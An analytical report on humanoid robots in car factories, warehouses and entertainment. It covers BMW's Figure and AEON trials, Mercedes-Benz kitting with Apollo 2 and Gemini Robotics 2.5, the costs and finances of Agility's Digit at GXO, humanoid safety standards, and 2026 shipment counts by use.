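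The human shape mainly saved BMW the work of rebuilding the station. Figure 02 took parts from racks or bins, as a worker does, and loaded a fixture that people could also load. If the robot broke down, a person could take its place, whereas a fixed arm might be in the way. BMW could also end the experiment without leaving a half-converted station. These advantages matter for a trial or a product that will soon change, but they matter less at a station that will do the same thing for years. The new barriers also cancelled some of them.

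The job didn't need legs either. Figure estimates that the robot took more than 1.2 million steps and walked over 200 miles. Spread over 30,000 cars, that is about 40 steps and 11 metres per car. Figure says the robot needed quick and accurate footwork to keep to its schedule, but a two-armed robot on a wheeled base could also have covered that distance, and it wouldn't have had to balance while it placed the parts.

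### BMW's next robots

BMW is testing its next humanoid, AEON, at its plant in Leipzig. The robot comes from the Swiss-based robotics division of the technology company Hexagon, and has a humanlike torso and two legs that end in wheels instead of feet. It is 1.65 metres tall, weighs 60 kg and moves at up to 2.5 metres per second, faster than a brisk walk. Its torso can take different hands, grippers or scanning tools. Having just spent ten months with a walking robot at Spartanburg, BMW was willing to use one that doesn't walk. In its accounts, BMW doesn't attribute the choice of wheels to anything it learned there, and Hexagon was already a long-standing supplier of sensors and software.

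BMW first assessed AEON on paper and in a laboratory, then tried it in the Leipzig plant in December 2025. It planned another test from April 2026 and a full pilot from that summer. The robot works on assembling high-voltage batteries and making exterior components. BMW wants to see whether one robot can be useful in several jobs, which is a better test of a general-purpose machine than 90,000 repetitions of one job. BMW's teams also plan to study how workstations could change to suit the robot. Such changes would remove some of the benefit of a body meant to fit existing workstations.

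Figure's robots have also returned to Spartanburg, for a more varied job. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (June 2026) reports that BMW was expanding its tests at both plants. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, describes the new work as sequencing. Figure 03 picks unsorted parts out of large containers and puts them in a trolley in the order in which cars will need them. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley to the workers on the assembly line. BMW says this kind of job is common in car factories. The new robot has touch sensors and cameras in its hands, and it charges wirelessly so that it can work for more of the day.

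Figure thinks this job shows why a robot should have a human shape. *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the robot picking parts with both hands while shifting its feet, then pulling a heavy metal cart along the line. The company calls this "structurally infeasible to solve with traditional, fixed automation". That may be true of an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid is not the only alternative. A pair of arms on a wheeled base can also move along a row of containers, and BMW already uses automated tugger trains and transport robots to move trolleys. Figure also calls the work at Spartanburg a first demonstration, so it is evidence that the robot can do the job, but not yet that it does so cheaply.

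Sequencing is still a better choice of job than sheet-metal loading, because a learned controller has more to offer. Loading repeats the same movements for every car, which is what a fixed arm does best. In sequencing, the parts may lie at different angles or partly cover one another, so a machine has to look at each one before it moves.

### Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz

Mercedes-Benz has chosen a very similar job for Apollo, a humanoid from the Texan company Apptronik, with which it has worked for years. By March 2025, Apollo robots had been on trial for about a year at plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and in Berlin, according to Heise's *Humanoid robots: Mercedes-Benz invests millions in Apptronik* (2025). Mercedes-Benz was then buying a stake in Apptronik, so it is now a customer with a financial interest in the robot's success.

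Mercedes-Benz said that staff with production experience taught the early robots through teleoperation and augmented reality, according to Assembly Magazine's *Mercedes-Benz Deploys Humanoids at Berlin Assembly Plant*. Robotics 24/7's *Apptronik unveils Apollo 2 humanoid robot* reports that Apptronik's newer robot, Apollo 2, gathers training data at sites that include Mercedes-Benz, partly under remote control and partly on its own.

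The latest results came in November 2026 with a new VLA from Google DeepMind, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable VLA. Apptronik, Mercedes-Benz and Google DeepMind tested it on Apollo 2 robots on working production lines in Kecskemét and in Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots did kitting, which means collecting the parts for a later assembly step. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains that the robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line required and put each into the right container. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

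*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 科创板日报, reports comments from Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas. He said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line. BMW, using a different robot and model, also found the move from laboratory to factory easier than expected. Both accounts come from people with an interest in reporting success.

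A few weeks of extra training is a short time by factory standards, but the 96% applies only to the job the robot had trained for. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some laboratory tasks on which the same model did worse. It closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging cup to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. These are still large gains over the previous model, which managed 29% with the cup and 0% on the other two tasks. A plant that gave the robot a second job would have to expect a success rate well below 96% at first.

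Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) calls the trial a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技 points out that Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed the trial's length, the number of attempts or the line speed. The robots reportedly worked autonomously, but neither report gives the number of interventions.

How much weight to give the result depends on the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 87% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be 95% to 97%.

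It is also unclear from the reports whether the 96% refers to single brackets or whole kits. Suppose a kit contains ten brackets and failures are independent. If 96% is the success rate per bracket, only about 66% of kits would be complete and correct. If it is the rate per kit, the robot handles each bracket correctly about 99.6% of the time, which means about a tenth as many failures per bracket.

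The job as described doesn't require legs. The robot has to reach into bins and put brackets in containers, and Apptronik sells Apollo 2 in a wheeled version as well as a walking one. Whether the job requires a humanlike hand is less clear. Apollo 2 has five fingers and 22 joint movements in each hand, which may help with brackets that lie tangled in a bin. But Gemini Robotics 2.5 also runs on a pair of arms with two-finger grippers, so the companies could test whether the hand matters by giving those arms the same brackets. Until someone runs that test, the 96% is evidence for the model and can't be credited to the robot's shape.

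### How much help a robot needs at 96%

A success rate of 96% may sound close to perfect. 智东西 quotes an online commenter who objected that on an assembly line the other 4% is what counts. How much it counts depends on how often the robot works and what happens after each failure. With r and p as in the cost formula:

Failures per hour = r × (1 − p)

At 60 attempts an hour, a robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails 2.4 times an hour, or once every 25 minutes. At 99.9%, it fails about once every 17 hours. The table assumes each failure takes a person two minutes to deal with. The last column shows the most each failure could cost, beyond the helper's time, before a human worker became cheaper. It uses the hypothetical robot from the cost comparison, which costs $7.60 an hour before any help, and a worker who costs $0.33 per task.

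| Success rate | Failures per hour | Average time between failures | Helper's time per hour | Highest affordable cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.4 | 25 minutes | 4.8 minutes | $3.80 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.2 minutes | $19 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 17 hours | 7 seconds | $205 |
| 99.99% | 0.006 | 167 hours | Under 1 second | About $2,100 |

At 96%, the helper is busy 8% of the time, so one person could in theory look after twelve robots. The practical number is lower because several robots may get stuck at once. With a single robot, the helper needs other work nearby that can be interrupted every 25 minutes. Otherwise each completed task costs about $0.65, roughly twice the worker's cost, even if the failures do no damage.

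Failures are less serious if the robot detects them, because a robot that drops a bracket can pick up another one. If it detects every failure and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, a second attempt raises the success rate from 96% to 99.84%, and a third raises it to 99.99%. Real robots won't do quite so well, because a bracket that is stuck in a corner of the bin will probably still be stuck on the second attempt. The 96% may also already include retries. Google now offers another model, Gemini 4 Argon, to analyse failed tasks and generate simulated training data, which could help with recurring failures.

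Unnoticed failures matter most. A dropped bracket causes a delay of a few seconds, which costs much less than the $3.80 in the table. A wrong bracket in the right container could cost far more, because it may reach the assembly line, where a worker has to find the correct one while the cars keep coming. A plant using a robot with a 96% success rate would therefore want a camera or a set of scales to check each kit before it leaves.

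Kitting leaves time for such a check because a plant can fill its containers before the line needs them. Loading a weld fixture leaves no spare time. If Figure 02 had run at its target pace with a success rate of 96%, it would have failed about 1.7 times an hour, and the welding robots would have had to wait each time until someone fixed the problem. At two minutes per failure, the station would have lost almost 6% of its working time. The same robot could therefore be reliable enough for kitting or sequencing but not for loading weld fixtures, the job BMW gave its first humanoid.

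## Warehouses: Agility's Digit

Delays usually matter less in a warehouse than at a weld station, because a plastic storage box that reaches the conveyor a minute late rarely holds up anything else. Digit, the two-legged robot from Agility Robotics in Oregon, mainly moves these boxes, known as totes. Its best-known user is GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies. Agility listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to disclose its sales, losses and prices, which Figure and Apptronik have not done.

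### Moving totes at Flowery Branch

GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, fills orders for the clothing brand Spanx. Small mobile robots carry totes through the building, and Digit lifts the totes from these robots onto a conveyor. Agility's fleet software, Arc, coordinates each handover, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The Robot Report says Arc also connects to the software a warehouse uses to track its stock.

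The job suits a robot with limited skills because totes are rigid and similar, and Digit doesn't need to recognise what is in them. GeekWire reports that Digit is about 5 feet 9 inches (175 cm) tall and can carry up to 35 pounds (16 kg).

GXO piloted Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental agreement in June 2024. By November 2025 the robots had moved 100,000 totes with about 98% accuracy. 钛媒体's *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026) spreads the total over 17 months and gets 196 totes a day, or about 275 if the site works only on weekdays. In an eight-hour shift, 196 totes is one every two and a half minutes. 钛媒体 estimates that a skilled worker could move as many in one shift.

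That doesn't prove that Digit is slow, because it may have worked short hours or received few totes from the mobile robots. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) notes that Agility's October 2026 slides list three robots at GXO, but neither company has published how many robots moved the 100,000 totes, how many hours they took, or how often people had to help. GXO was still quoting the same total in October 2026, almost a year after Digit reached it, so we can't tell whether the pace has improved.

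Agility also reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its customers, only about twice the 31,000 hours it plans to get from a single robot.

An accuracy of 98%, or about 2,000 errors in 100,000 totes, would be acceptable for this job if mistakes cost little. The hypothetical robot in the cost comparison needed only 88% to match a worker when each failure cost $1. But Agility measures accuracy "while on-task", so the figure doesn't measure time spent waiting or out of service. Mistakes can also cost more than a dropped box. In Warehouse Automation's *GXO CEO Patrick Kelleher*, Kelleher says that misplaced stock is a frequent problem with humanoids and that an item in the wrong place can cause trouble throughout the warehouse's records. People still have to check and correct the robots' work.

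GXO plans to use Digit at two more sites, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that both will start with the current model, Digit 4, in early 2027. GXO has presumably found the robot useful, since it is ordering more after two years. But Kelleher said GXO had not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years, according to Nexithon Technologies, which cites Forbes. The new sites are therefore partly an investment in learning how to use the robots.

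GXO has also signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years, subject to successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) puts Apollo's efficiency at 96% of a person's in tests that included kitting. Apollo's success rate in kitting at Mercedes-Benz was also 96%, so the article's figure may be a success rate misreported as efficiency.

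### Agility's revenue and its 1,000-robot order

Agility's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from selling robots. Its advertised rent for the next model, Digit 5, is $8,500 a month, so the revenue would cover six months' rent on between three and four robots. Existing customers may pay less for Digit 4, and some of the revenue may come from training or other services, but the total is still very little for a company valued at $2.5 billion.

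In 2025 Agility had sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Nearly two thirds of those sales were to related parties, meaning customers with other ties to the company, such as shareholders. One shareholder had ordered five robots for $1.05 million, or $210,000 each, according to an investor's analysis of the September filing (Sankar, 2026, *Agility Robotics*). That is close to the $200,000 purchase price Agility assumes for Digit 5.

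Counts of Digit's workplaces vary because some sources include sites still waiting for robots. Crowe describes nine customer sites as deployed. 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026) reports that Digit was in use, or soon would be, at all nine, and Nexithon Technologies calls them "committed". Each site has few robots. The parts maker Schaeffler says it has three Digits in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Toyota's Canadian factories had contracted for seven and were deploying three in April.

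The filings include an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 Digit 5 robots. Sankar explains that the customer is renting them for three years, at about $100,000 per robot per year. Agility still owns the robots when the contract ends. At the advertised rate, 36 months' rent would be $306,000 per robot. Rent normally covers the robot, its software and its maintenance, and Agility charges another $25,000 for deployment.

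The $300,000 pays for three years, including upkeep, so a robot working 4,000 hours a year costs $25 an hour. If it were instead the purchase price of a robot that lasted five years, the cost would be $15 an hour before upkeep. A customer who bought a Digit would pay about $400,000 over five years, including deployment and upkeep, or $20 an hour. None of these figures includes supervision.

The purchase figure depends on the robot lasting five years. In 2025 Agility reduced the book value of its equipment, mostly robots, by $2.8 million. Sankar suspects older robots were leaving service early. If a purchased Digit lasted only three years, its cost would rise to about $27 an hour.

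The order also depends on Agility meeting certain milestones and providing features that it has not specified publicly. The unnamed customer is a related party and, according to 智东西, will receive 453 warrants for each robot if it orders at least 1,000. A warrant is a right to buy a share at a set price, so the customer gains if Agility's share price rises. It might therefore accept robots that don't quite pay for themselves. An equally large order from a company with no such interest would be much better evidence of demand.

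Deliveries should begin in 2027. Agility plans to give some customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of that year and make it generally available by the end of the year. By November 2026 it had built about ten. It hopes to have around 800 at work in 2027, too few to fill this order, and about 7,000 by 2030.

Renters also depend on Agility staying in business, because it provides the software and repairs. In September its management warned that the company did not have enough cash for the following year. *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the listing and related financing then raised about $465 million before expenses. That is more than four times the cash Agility used in 2025, so the company is no longer in immediate danger of running out.

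### Digit against a worker, a conveyor and a wheeled arm

A rented robot costs the same whether it works one shift or three, so its hourly cost falls as the warehouse runs it for more shifts. Sankar starts from the median American wage for this kind of work, $18.38 an hour, and estimates that payroll taxes and benefits, or an agency's fee, raise it to between $24 and $28. Agility uses $30.50 for a worker's hourly cost. The table shows what share of a person's pace Digit would need to reach to match a person's cost per tote. It leaves out the deployment fee and any human help.

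| Schedule | Hours a year | Rent per hour | Pace needed to match a $26 worker | Pace needed to match a $30.50 worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift, five days a week | 2,080 | $49 | 189% | 161% |
| About two shifts | 4,000 | $25.50 | 98% | 84% |
| 120 hours a week | 6,240 | $16.35 | 63% | 54% |
| 20 hours every day | 7,300 | $14 | 54% | 46% |

Digit would have to work much faster than a person at a site that runs one shift, and nearly as fast as a person at a site that runs two. Only a site that runs almost around the clock could afford a robot that works at half a person's pace, and even then there would need to be enough totes to move at night. If a second Digit has to take over while the first one charges, the customer also pays rent on two robots for one station.

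钛媒体 uses the 20-hour schedule to criticise Agility's comparison with wages. Digit costs $14 an hour, which is 46% of the $30.50 Agility uses for a worker. If Digit moved only a fifth as many totes per hour as a worker, each tote would cost 2.3 times as much to move. The one-fifth rate is 钛媒体's assumption, and nobody has published a measured rate.

The known total at Flowery Branch, an average of about 5,900 totes a month, allows a rough check. If a single Digit at $8,500 a month had moved them all, each tote would have cost $1.45, and a worker at $30.50 an hour would have been cheaper if they moved more than 21 totes an hour. With three robots, each tote would have cost $4.34, and the worker would have been cheaper above seven an hour. GXO's actual rent is not public, but these numbers help explain why the company has not yet earned a return.

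Kelleher expects a humanoid's total operating cost to be $15 to $20 an hour within two years and considers this necessary for a return, according to *AI Data Center Demand to TRIPLE by 2030*, FreightWaves' summary of an interview. At the advertised rent, Digit would have to work 98 hours a week to cost $20 an hour and 131 to cost $15. The summary also gives current operating costs of $10 to $15 an hour, which presumably exclude some of the cost of the robot.

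Agility could reach Kelleher's target by charging less. Sankar reports that the parts for one Digit 5 should cost about $150,000 at launch. With installation and five years of service, Agility would spend $240,000 per robot, or $12 an hour on a two-shift schedule. Agility hopes to cut the cost of parts to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000, which would bring its hourly cost to about $8.25 and then $6. These figures exclude research, offices and the cost of borrowing. The reductions also depend on large sales, which may depend on lower prices.

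Instead of using Digit or a worker, GXO could change the machines on either side. Mobile robots with powered rollers on top can drive up to a conveyor and roll a tote straight onto it, with no lifting. Where the totes travel on shelves, a fixed lift or a short extra conveyor might transfer them. Any of these would move totes faster than Digit and be easier to maintain. Three Digits cost $306,000 a year at the advertised rate, so GXO would save money in the long run if it could rebuild the handover point for less than a few years of that rent.

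However, GXO runs warehouses under contract, and a customer may leave or change its products before a new conveyor has paid for itself. Digit can move to another site, or serve several handover points in turn if none is busy enough to justify its own equipment. GXO also has trouble finding workers, and Kelleher told Brady (2026), in *GXO CEO*, that a quarter of its warehouse staff leave each year.

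A wheeled robot with an arm would have most of Digit's advantages. It could move between stations or sites, and ordinary industrial arms can lift 16 kg. If yearly upkeep were 15% of its price, the middle of the range for service robots, it could cost up to $229,000 including setup and still total no more than Digit's $400,000 over five years. That is almost four times what the laboratory arm in *Models Matter* cost with its setup, which leaves $169,000 for wheels, a stronger arm and perhaps a second one. A wheeled robot that costs more than Digit would be hard to justify on a flat warehouse floor. GXO seems to be considering wheels, since Brady reports that it is testing humanoids on wheels as well as on legs.

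### Why a robot that balances needs a fence

An emergency stop makes most machines safe by cutting their power. A conveyor stops moving, and brakes hold an industrial arm still. Digit stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a 70 kg robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, as much as Digit's heaviest tote would release in a fall of 3.5 metres.

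Machinery standards also allow a gentler stop, in which the machine brings itself to rest under power and then switches off. A humanoid could stop walking, put down its load and sit or kneel before cutting the power to its motors. But this takes time, and it relies on the same motors, sensors and battery that keep the robot balanced. If a fault in one of those caused the emergency, the robot may fall before it can sit down. A wheeled robot with a broad base can switch off right away without falling over.

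The standards body ISO is writing a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. In its proposal, ISO said that none of its existing standards covered them. The one for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial sites. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*.

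By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft stage, at which national members comment on the text. It still needed a formal public draft and a vote before publication. Germany's standards body, DIN, opened a project in March 2026 to adopt it in Europe. Until ISO publishes it, a warehouse has to use its own risk assessment and the general rules for machinery to show that a humanoid is safe.

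ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of movement that could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it sets no general distance between robots and workers. A planned second part will deal with fitting the robots into a workplace, where questions about fences and walkways mostly arise. The draft also leaves out hazards specific to freezers. Kelleher has mentioned humanoids that work at minus 32 degrees, so even the finished standard would not cover all the risks of one job GXO has in mind.

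Operators still keep Digit and people apart. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility’s First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More*, describes working beside people without a cage as a major advance planned for Digit 5. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) reports that Digit was the first humanoid to pass a field safety audit by a laboratory that the American workplace safety regulator recognises. The audit is useful evidence about the installation that the laboratory inspected, but it doesn't show that Digit can safely walk among workers elsewhere.

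A fence removes much of the reason for giving a warehouse robot a human shape, because GXO can't simply put Digit where a worker used to stand. The warehouse has to give up floor space, reroute its workers and leave gaps big enough for totes but not for people. If Digit stops working, someone has to make the area safe before taking over. An industrial arm also works behind a fence, costs less and doesn't fall. Digit can still walk between stations inside its enclosure, and a fence is easier to remove than a conveyor.

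Digit 5 could restore some of this advantage if it can work without barriers. It would have to detect an approaching person early enough to stop safely. Safety engineers often assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so a person would cover 3.2 metres if the robot needed two seconds to reach a stable position. Allowing another 1.75 metres for the length of the robot if it fell, Digit would have to react when the person was still about 5 metres away, or further if it was holding a tote in front of it.

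In a busy aisle, that could mean stopping often. If someone came too close every ten minutes and the robot stopped for a minute each time, it would lose 10% of its working time. At two shifts a day, that would raise the rent from $25.50 to about $28 per productive hour, and Digit would have to work faster than Sankar's $26 worker to break even. A robot that could keep moving safely while people walked past would avoid this cost, and that is easier with a stable wheeled base than with legs.

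## Shows, shops and laboratories: who buys most humanoids now

Agility had built only about ten of its newest robots by November 2026. Chinese companies were shipping about 4,000 humanoids a month that year, mostly to customers who didn't need them to carry boxes or load machines. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, over 60% of them for entertainment, research, education and recording training data. These buyers care little about the cost per completed task, so their orders aren't evidence that humanoids can compete with workers or specialised machines.

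### How many humanoids companies ship

Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 40,000. Smart Analytics Global gives the lowest count (TechNode, 2026, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*), and a Chinese industry committee gives the highest (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). Counts from the research firm IDC (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*) and a Chinese industry alliance (ChinaTechNews, 2026) fall in between. The table also shows the two largest makers, Unitree and the Shanghai company AgiBot.

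| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | From AgiBot | From Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 |
| Industry alliance | Over 30,000 (Chinese makers only) | No figure | No figure |
| Industry committee | Over 40,000 (China only) | No figure | No figure |

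Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a humanoid. IDC includes robots with a "semi-human form", typically a torso, head and two arms, even if they move on wheels (Tarre, 2026, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*). Counterpoint includes the Chinese maker Galbot, whose industrial robot has wheels. The International Federation of Robotics' figure of about 7,000 for 2025 left out robots shorter than 140 cm, such as Unitree's popular G1, which is about 130 cm tall. For the same year, the research firm Omdia's figure was about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026) and IDC's was about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026, *IDC report*).

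Definitions can't explain all the differences between the counts, because the firms also disagree about individual companies. IDC counts fewer robots from AgiBot and Unitree than Counterpoint does, but its total is larger. That leaves about 11,000 robots from all other makers in IDC's count, compared with fewer than 6,000 in Counterpoint's. IDC may cover more small companies or accept more of their products as humanoids. The two Chinese industry bodies have an interest in reporting large numbers, and their totals are hard to reconcile with anyone else's.

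Most of the robots stay in China. Koetsier explains that the 77.9% in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) is the share Chinese customers bought. Chinese companies made 95% of the robots, so foreign makers supplied about 5%, not 22%.

### What the buyers do with them

Counterpoint's shares give these approximate numbers for the first half of 2026.

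| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | Over 60% | 13,000 to 14,000 |
| Guiding visitors and shop work | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

IDC's split is similar. Koetsier reports that 69% of shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% the year before. The rest went to practical uses, which are growing quickly from a small base. They accounted for some 7,700 robots in the first six months of 2026. The previous year's 16.2% share would be only about 2,900 robots, even if it applied to all of 2025.

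Smart Analytics Global puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, which seems to contradict both firms. In Counterpoint's figures, factories, warehouses, shops and guiding total only 37%. The most likely explanation is that Smart Analytics Global counts robots that perform for a fee as "commercial".

Shipments passed 16,000 in the third quarter, and Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the growth to parks, shops and public places. UBTECH, a Chinese maker known for its factory robots, shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year. According to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), it had 19.8% of the third-quarter market, or about 3,200 robots, helped by a new line of lifelike robots that interact with visitors. Compared with an average quarter in the first half, UBTECH accounts for over half of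 the increase in total shipments.

Customers tend to buy humanoids with legs when people will watch or study the robot, and with wheels when they want it to handle things. Tarre reports that walking humanoids went mainly into guiding, shop assistance, performances, education and research. Wheeled ones sold for data collection, manufacturing and warehouses, where mobility and cost matter more.

### AgiBot and Unitree

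AgiBot sells a full-size A series, a small X series and a G series for production lines. The X2 is common in China's market for rented performers, and AgiBot promotes its own rental service. Small robots make up most of its volume. CGTN reports that only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids it shipped in 2025 were full-size. IDC defines full-size as at least 1.5 metres tall, according to Zhang in *IDC报告:2025年全球人形机器人出货量激增508%*.

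AgiBot took in 1.05 billion yuan in 2025 and nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). In each period, that is a little over 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) per robot shipped. This only approximates the price of a robot, since revenue can include services and rentals. The article doesn't give AgiBot's profit.

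Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan on revenue of 1.817 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a margin of 21%. Agility, by comparison, lost heavily in 2025. Unitree's main humanoid is the G1, which sells mostly to researchers and teachers. The company also sells four-legged robots, so not all of its profit came from humanoids, but it makes money without having to replace warehouse staff. In August it became the first humanoid maker to list shares on China's domestic market, as Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports.

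China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026), citing Unitree's prospectus, reports that the company's average selling price fell from 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024 and 167,000 in the first three quarters of 2025. Its R1 now starts at 26,900 yuan, just under $4,000. The 72% drop in about two years makes the 3% annual decline in Anthropic's forecast look far too slow for humanoids, but much of the drop probably comes from selling smaller robots.

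Average prices for the whole market can mislead because they depend on which robots are sold. Koetsier describes humanoids as becoming more affordable because IDC's average fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. But IDC's totals for 2025, $440 million in revenue from 18,000 robots, work out at only $24,000 each, and compared with that figure the average has risen. Leju Robotics offers better evidence of falling prices because its figure covers a single series, the Kuavo, whose average price fell by nearly 26% in 2025, to 308,100 yuan (about $45,000).

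Kuavo's price is already within the $20,000 to $50,000 range that McKinsey considers competitive, and Astribot's industrial T1, which starts at 89,900 yuan ($13,000), is below it. Yet factories and warehouses took only 18% of humanoids in the first half of 2026. The main obstacle for Chinese buyers is now the robots' limited abilities rather than their price.

### When the shape is what the customer wants

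Ai Lin, a livestreamer in Hangzhou, bought a humanoid for $30,000 and rents it out for 3,000 yuan ($443) a day. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese robots have captivated the world* (2026) describes customers who use such robots to draw crowds at exhibitions, perform at events or help with a marriage proposal. At that rental rate, Ai recovers the purchase price after 68 days of bookings, not counting transport, repairs and staff. Ai still calls today's robots "basically oversized toys" because they can't operate on their own.

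A show removes most of the difficulties humanoids have in factories. The robot can repeat a preprogrammed dance, it doesn't have to grip anything, and two hours of battery life may be plenty. A full-time operator is affordable too, since eight hours at $30 an hour would cost $240, little more than half the daily fee. A missed step does almost no harm, although a fall near the audience could injure someone.

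A show also depends on the human shape in a way that moving totes doesn't, because people come to see a machine that looks and moves like a person. A pair of arms on a cart would not attract the same crowd, so legs are worth their cost in a show even on a flat floor. But a humanoid's speed is a poor guide to its usefulness elsewhere. Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026) reports that humanoids beat human records for the 100 metres and the high jump at a Beijing competition in August 2026, but are still having trouble getting into factories.

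The argument for a human shape is weaker in shops and visitor centres. A humanoid guide may attract attention, but a screen can answer the same questions. Galbot's pharmacy robots, a joint project with the delivery company Meituan, have moved from a pilot to regular operation, but their obvious competitor is an automatic dispenser, which needs no human shape. However, Counterpoint calls retail sites, including unstaffed pharmacies, vital for gathering training data, so a robot there may be worth more to its maker than it earns from customers.

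Laboratories buy humanoids for different reasons. Researchers who study walking or balance need legs, and a team that uses the same robot as other teams can reuse their software and check their results. Counterpoint cites mature software tools as one reason the G1 and AgiBot's X series remain popular. A cheap robot with a small payload is acceptable for experiments that don't involve lifting, and laboratories can tolerate failed attempts because they are part of the research.

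Data collection only partly requires a human shape. A company that intends to sell humanoids has good reason to record data on robots with the same arms, hands and cameras as its product, but these robots rarely need legs, which is consistent with the demand for wheeled models. Much of this data will be worth less if buyers eventually prefer another kind of robot.

Robots in training centres may be productive for only a few hours a day. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a centre in Cixi with 40 robots and mock-ups of work from nine local industries. Once fully operational, the centre expects just over 90 hours of effective training a day, or about two and a quarter hours per robot. That would be far too little for a robot replacing a factory worker, but the centre only has to produce recordings.

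### How much of this demand could last

Theme parks are probably the most reliable entertainment customers, because even a robot that has been there for a while is new to most visitors. AgiBot may have close to 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong parks by the end of 2026, according to a forecast in Infox.ru's article. Rental firms face more risk, because their customers can lose interest and anyone can undercut them by buying a cheaper robot. At 1,000 yuan a day, Ai's robot would have needed about 200 days of bookings to recover its price, while an R1 would need 27 if customers accepted the smaller robot.

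Demand from data-collection centres may end whether or not the data proves useful. If models become good enough, robots can record more data while they work, and if the models fall short, funders may give up. Companies are also trying to replace some robot recordings with cheaper recordings of people. For now, government support helps sustain demand. Xinhua describes a national programme to train humanoids in real workplaces and build the capacity to deploy about 10,000 of them by the end of 2026. Universities will presumably keep buying, but a laboratory needs only a handful of robots and doesn't need a new fleet every year.

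In the first half of 2026, about 8,000 humanoids shipped for uses other than entertainment, research, education and data collection. That was more than the entire market of roughly 5,600 a year earlier. But over half of those 8,000 were for guiding and shop work, where some of the appeal is also novelty, leaving about 4,000 for other uses.

Manufacturers are building for a much larger market. The data company GGII, quoted in China Daily, expects Chinese output to exceed 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and possibly reach 200,000, while Counterpoint projects worldwide shipments of just over 50,000. Chan (2026) reports in *China can build humanoids at scale* that some experts already think demand lags behind production capacity. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, and many of them will be in trouble if demand from shows and data centres falls before factories start buying in volume.

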